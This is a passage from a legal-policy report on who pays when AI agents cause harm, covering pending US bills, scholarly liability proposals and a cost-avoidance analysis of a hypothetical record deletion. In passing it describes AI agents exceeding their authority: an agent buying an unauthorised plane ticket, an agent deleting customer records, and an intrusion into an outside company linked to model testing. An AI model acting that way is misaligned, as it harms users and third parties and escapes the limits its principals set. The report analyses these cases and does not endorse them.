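Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has focused on consumers' AI agents. He introduced S. 5051, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

Senator Warner's proposal would let users authorise an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to give it access on fair terms. That would change the background to disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees a chance for truly independent AI agents to counterbalance the platforms' power over users.

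Providers of these AI agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and owe users duties much like those of a legal agent. One is a duty of loyalty, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the June draft by Senator Mark Warner's office. Davis Wright Tremaine lists others, including following the user's instructions, acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keeping records that can be audited in real time. Contracts could not waive these duties. Under the June draft, a provider would also need the user's specific consent before passing authority to another AI agent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

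Government standards bodies would identify ways to make consent verifiable, limited in scope and easy to withdraw. This would give courts better evidence of what someone had approved. For the baker whose AI agent bought a plane ticket, the record of consent might show permission to buy baking supplies but not travel.

The record would not determine who pays for the ticket. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when the agent exceeds its authority. The FTC could penalise a provider that breached its duties, but the baker would still need a claim under existing law to recover the $1,800.

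### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will work better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, agrees. On 9 October the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

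A good argument for waiting to legislate is that courts can adapt negligence and product liability to particular facts. Ohm praised the common law for this flexibility. A statute that Congress writes after one alarming incident may fit the next one badly.

The objection is that existing law does not do what Bessent described, because creators are not liable for everything they build. A claimant usually has to prove a defect or carelessness, and may recover nothing for purely financial loss. Taken literally, Bessent's sentence is closer to Trahan's draft than to the law the administration wants to keep. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) also reports that legal experts doubt present cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum, a researcher quoted there, thinks it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what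 they tell models to do.

Waiting for courts to settle the law also puts approvers at risk. In an earlier statement to senators, LawAI, a research institute, warned that uncertainty in liability law could "penalize the wrong actors" and leave victims without compensation. While the law on developers remains uncertain, claimants may find it easiest to sue the person recorded as approving the action.

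### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan many AI bills when they take control in January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among the bills' subjects. Congress had passed none of the five bills by early December.

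Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will have to introduce them again. Other senators will have to take the lead on Durbin's and Lummis's proposals because neither ran for re-election.

The president could also veto new bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours light-touch rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a liability bill would need many Republican votes. Hawley's support for two of the five bills shows that some Republicans are willing, though he disagreed with much of his party at the September hearing.

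A compromise could also take rights away from claimants. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could displace California's rule against blaming the AI.

### What scholars propose

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, courts should judge their conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind the software to those standards. A court could also treat an AI program as though it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. If an attack on an outside company was a foreseeable result of testing models with hacking skills, OpenAI could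 not defend itself by proving that nobody intended the attack.

An objective standard works well for compensation. It is harder to defend for prison sentences, because requiring intent protects people who made an honest mistake. Under an objective standard, a court must also decide which of several companies should have reduced the risk, and Ayres and Balkin's approach has no simple formula for dividing the loss among them.

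In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties on the AI agent itself. The law could do this without granting the agent rights or making it a legal person. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. Human subordinates sometimes refuse illegal orders because of conscience or fear of prison, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI agents that would obey any order.

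Under this proposal, an AI agent would have to refuse some instructions even if a manager had approved them, such as one it recognised as an illegal intrusion. The proposal might also strengthen claims against employers. If an AI agent could breach a duty of its own, a court could hold the deployer vicariously liable without finding that any employee was careless.

Software with legal duties would still have no money, so a person or company would have to pay when it broke them. Many legal duties are also too vague to build into software reliably. "Do not hack" is fairly clear, but lawyers may take months to settle whether a contract allows someone to delete a customer's old files. The proposal is therefore more convincing for serious crimes than for accidents like Action B.

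In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil advocates strict liability, arguing that courts could treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. Negligence liability depends on whether a developer skipped a known precaution. Strict liability would also encourage the developer to look for precautions that courts don't know about, or to delay a release if it can't find any.

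Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, so liability gives developers too little reason to avoid the risk. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion. Weil would let the jury in the $1 million case add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. The court would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and the award could be 100 times the victim's loss. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the loss will satisfy the Constitution.

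The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has turned a similar idea into a model bill. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers and end users. The group reasons that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure against losses on that scale. Its separate product liability model would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with shares based on what each contributed. That model would also void contracts that shift an advanced developer's liability onto other businesses. It would come much closer than the first bill to the division in Action B.

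In ordinary cases, strict liability for developers leaves the distributor with less reason to limit its AI agent's access or give its staff time to review requests, because the software company pays for every wrongful deletion. Courts can reduce this problem by making careless deployers pay part of the damages, but they then have to decide who was careless, which is much of the work strict liability was meant to avoid.

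Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang offer a method for that work in *Operational Agency* (2026). They would examine an AI system's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. They would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent and its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, while its safety features would help show how much care its makers took. They would then use a causal diagram to connect the developer, deployer and user to the harm.

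In Action B, the diagram would link the deletion to the software company's screen, the distributor's grant of access and the employee's click. It would help a jury see that the click was only one of several causes, but it would not show what percentage to assign to each. The experts needed to prepare it could also cost more than many claims are worth. The fact that a system seems to pursue a goal does not prove that its developer intended the result.

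### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This principle can be roughly applied to the earlier example of a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, which would cost the software company $200,000 a year across its 2,000 deployers, less than half of what it would save.

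Suppose each deployer tries to prevent the same loss through human review alone. An employee earning $36 an hour spends five minutes on each of ten deletion requests a day. That costs $30 a day, or $7,500 over 250 working days. For all 2,000 deployers, the total is $15 million a year, 75 times the cost of the delay, and the review would still miss some mistakes.

These invented figures leave out other errors a reviewer might catch. They also average safe requests with dangerous ones, and spending five minutes on a request as vague as "remove unused storage" would still be sensible. But they show why a law that put the whole loss on approvers would be wasteful. The developer can change one screen or add one delay for everybody, while thousands of approvers would each have to notice the problem.

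Some precautions are up to the deployer. Only the distributor knows which folders hold its customers' records, and it can remove the AI agent's access to them in minutes. It also decides how many approval requests each employee receives. A rule like the one in the AI LEAD Act would usually release the deployer from the lawsuit if the developer is solvent, which would reduce the deployer's incentive to take these precautions.

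There is some evidence that making people answer for their decisions improves review. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. However, the volunteers could check the aid's output. Accountability will not help an employee who can see only three words and no file names, except perhaps by encouraging them to refuse.

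Legal liability also differs from having to explain a decision to a supervisor. An employee with $50,000 in savings cannot pay $900,000, so liability beyond the first $50,000 adds little deterrence. The employer usually pays. An employee who did fear financial ruin might reject every unclear request, including useful ones, or find a job with fewer approvals to make.

Holding approvers liable is therefore most likely to improve review when they have the power, information, judgment and time that Crootof and colleagues call for. If the approval screen hid the danger, liability mostly shifts blame away from the companies that could have fixed the screen.

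### Action B under the five bills

In the table, the distributor and the software company can both pay unless otherwise noted. "Existing law" means the rules on negligence, product liability and contract described in earlier sections.

| Bill | Does it apply to Action B? | Who bears the $900,000 | Effect of the employee's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably not, because the distributor had given the AI agent access to the records and nobody hacked anything | Existing law decides | None under the bill |
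| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Possibly, if the final text covers lost business records | The software company, even if it took reasonable care | Unsettled; it might support a claim for contribution from the distributor |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, but a customer that is a company may have no right to sue | The software company if its product was defective or it was careless; the distributor in its place if the software company is insolvent | Does not by itself make the distributor liable under the bill |
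| RISE Act | Does not apply, because the employee was not a licensed professional serving a client | Existing law decides | None under the bill |
| AI AGENT Act | Does not apply, because this was an internal clean-up and not a consumer's use of a large online platform | Existing law decides | None under the bill |
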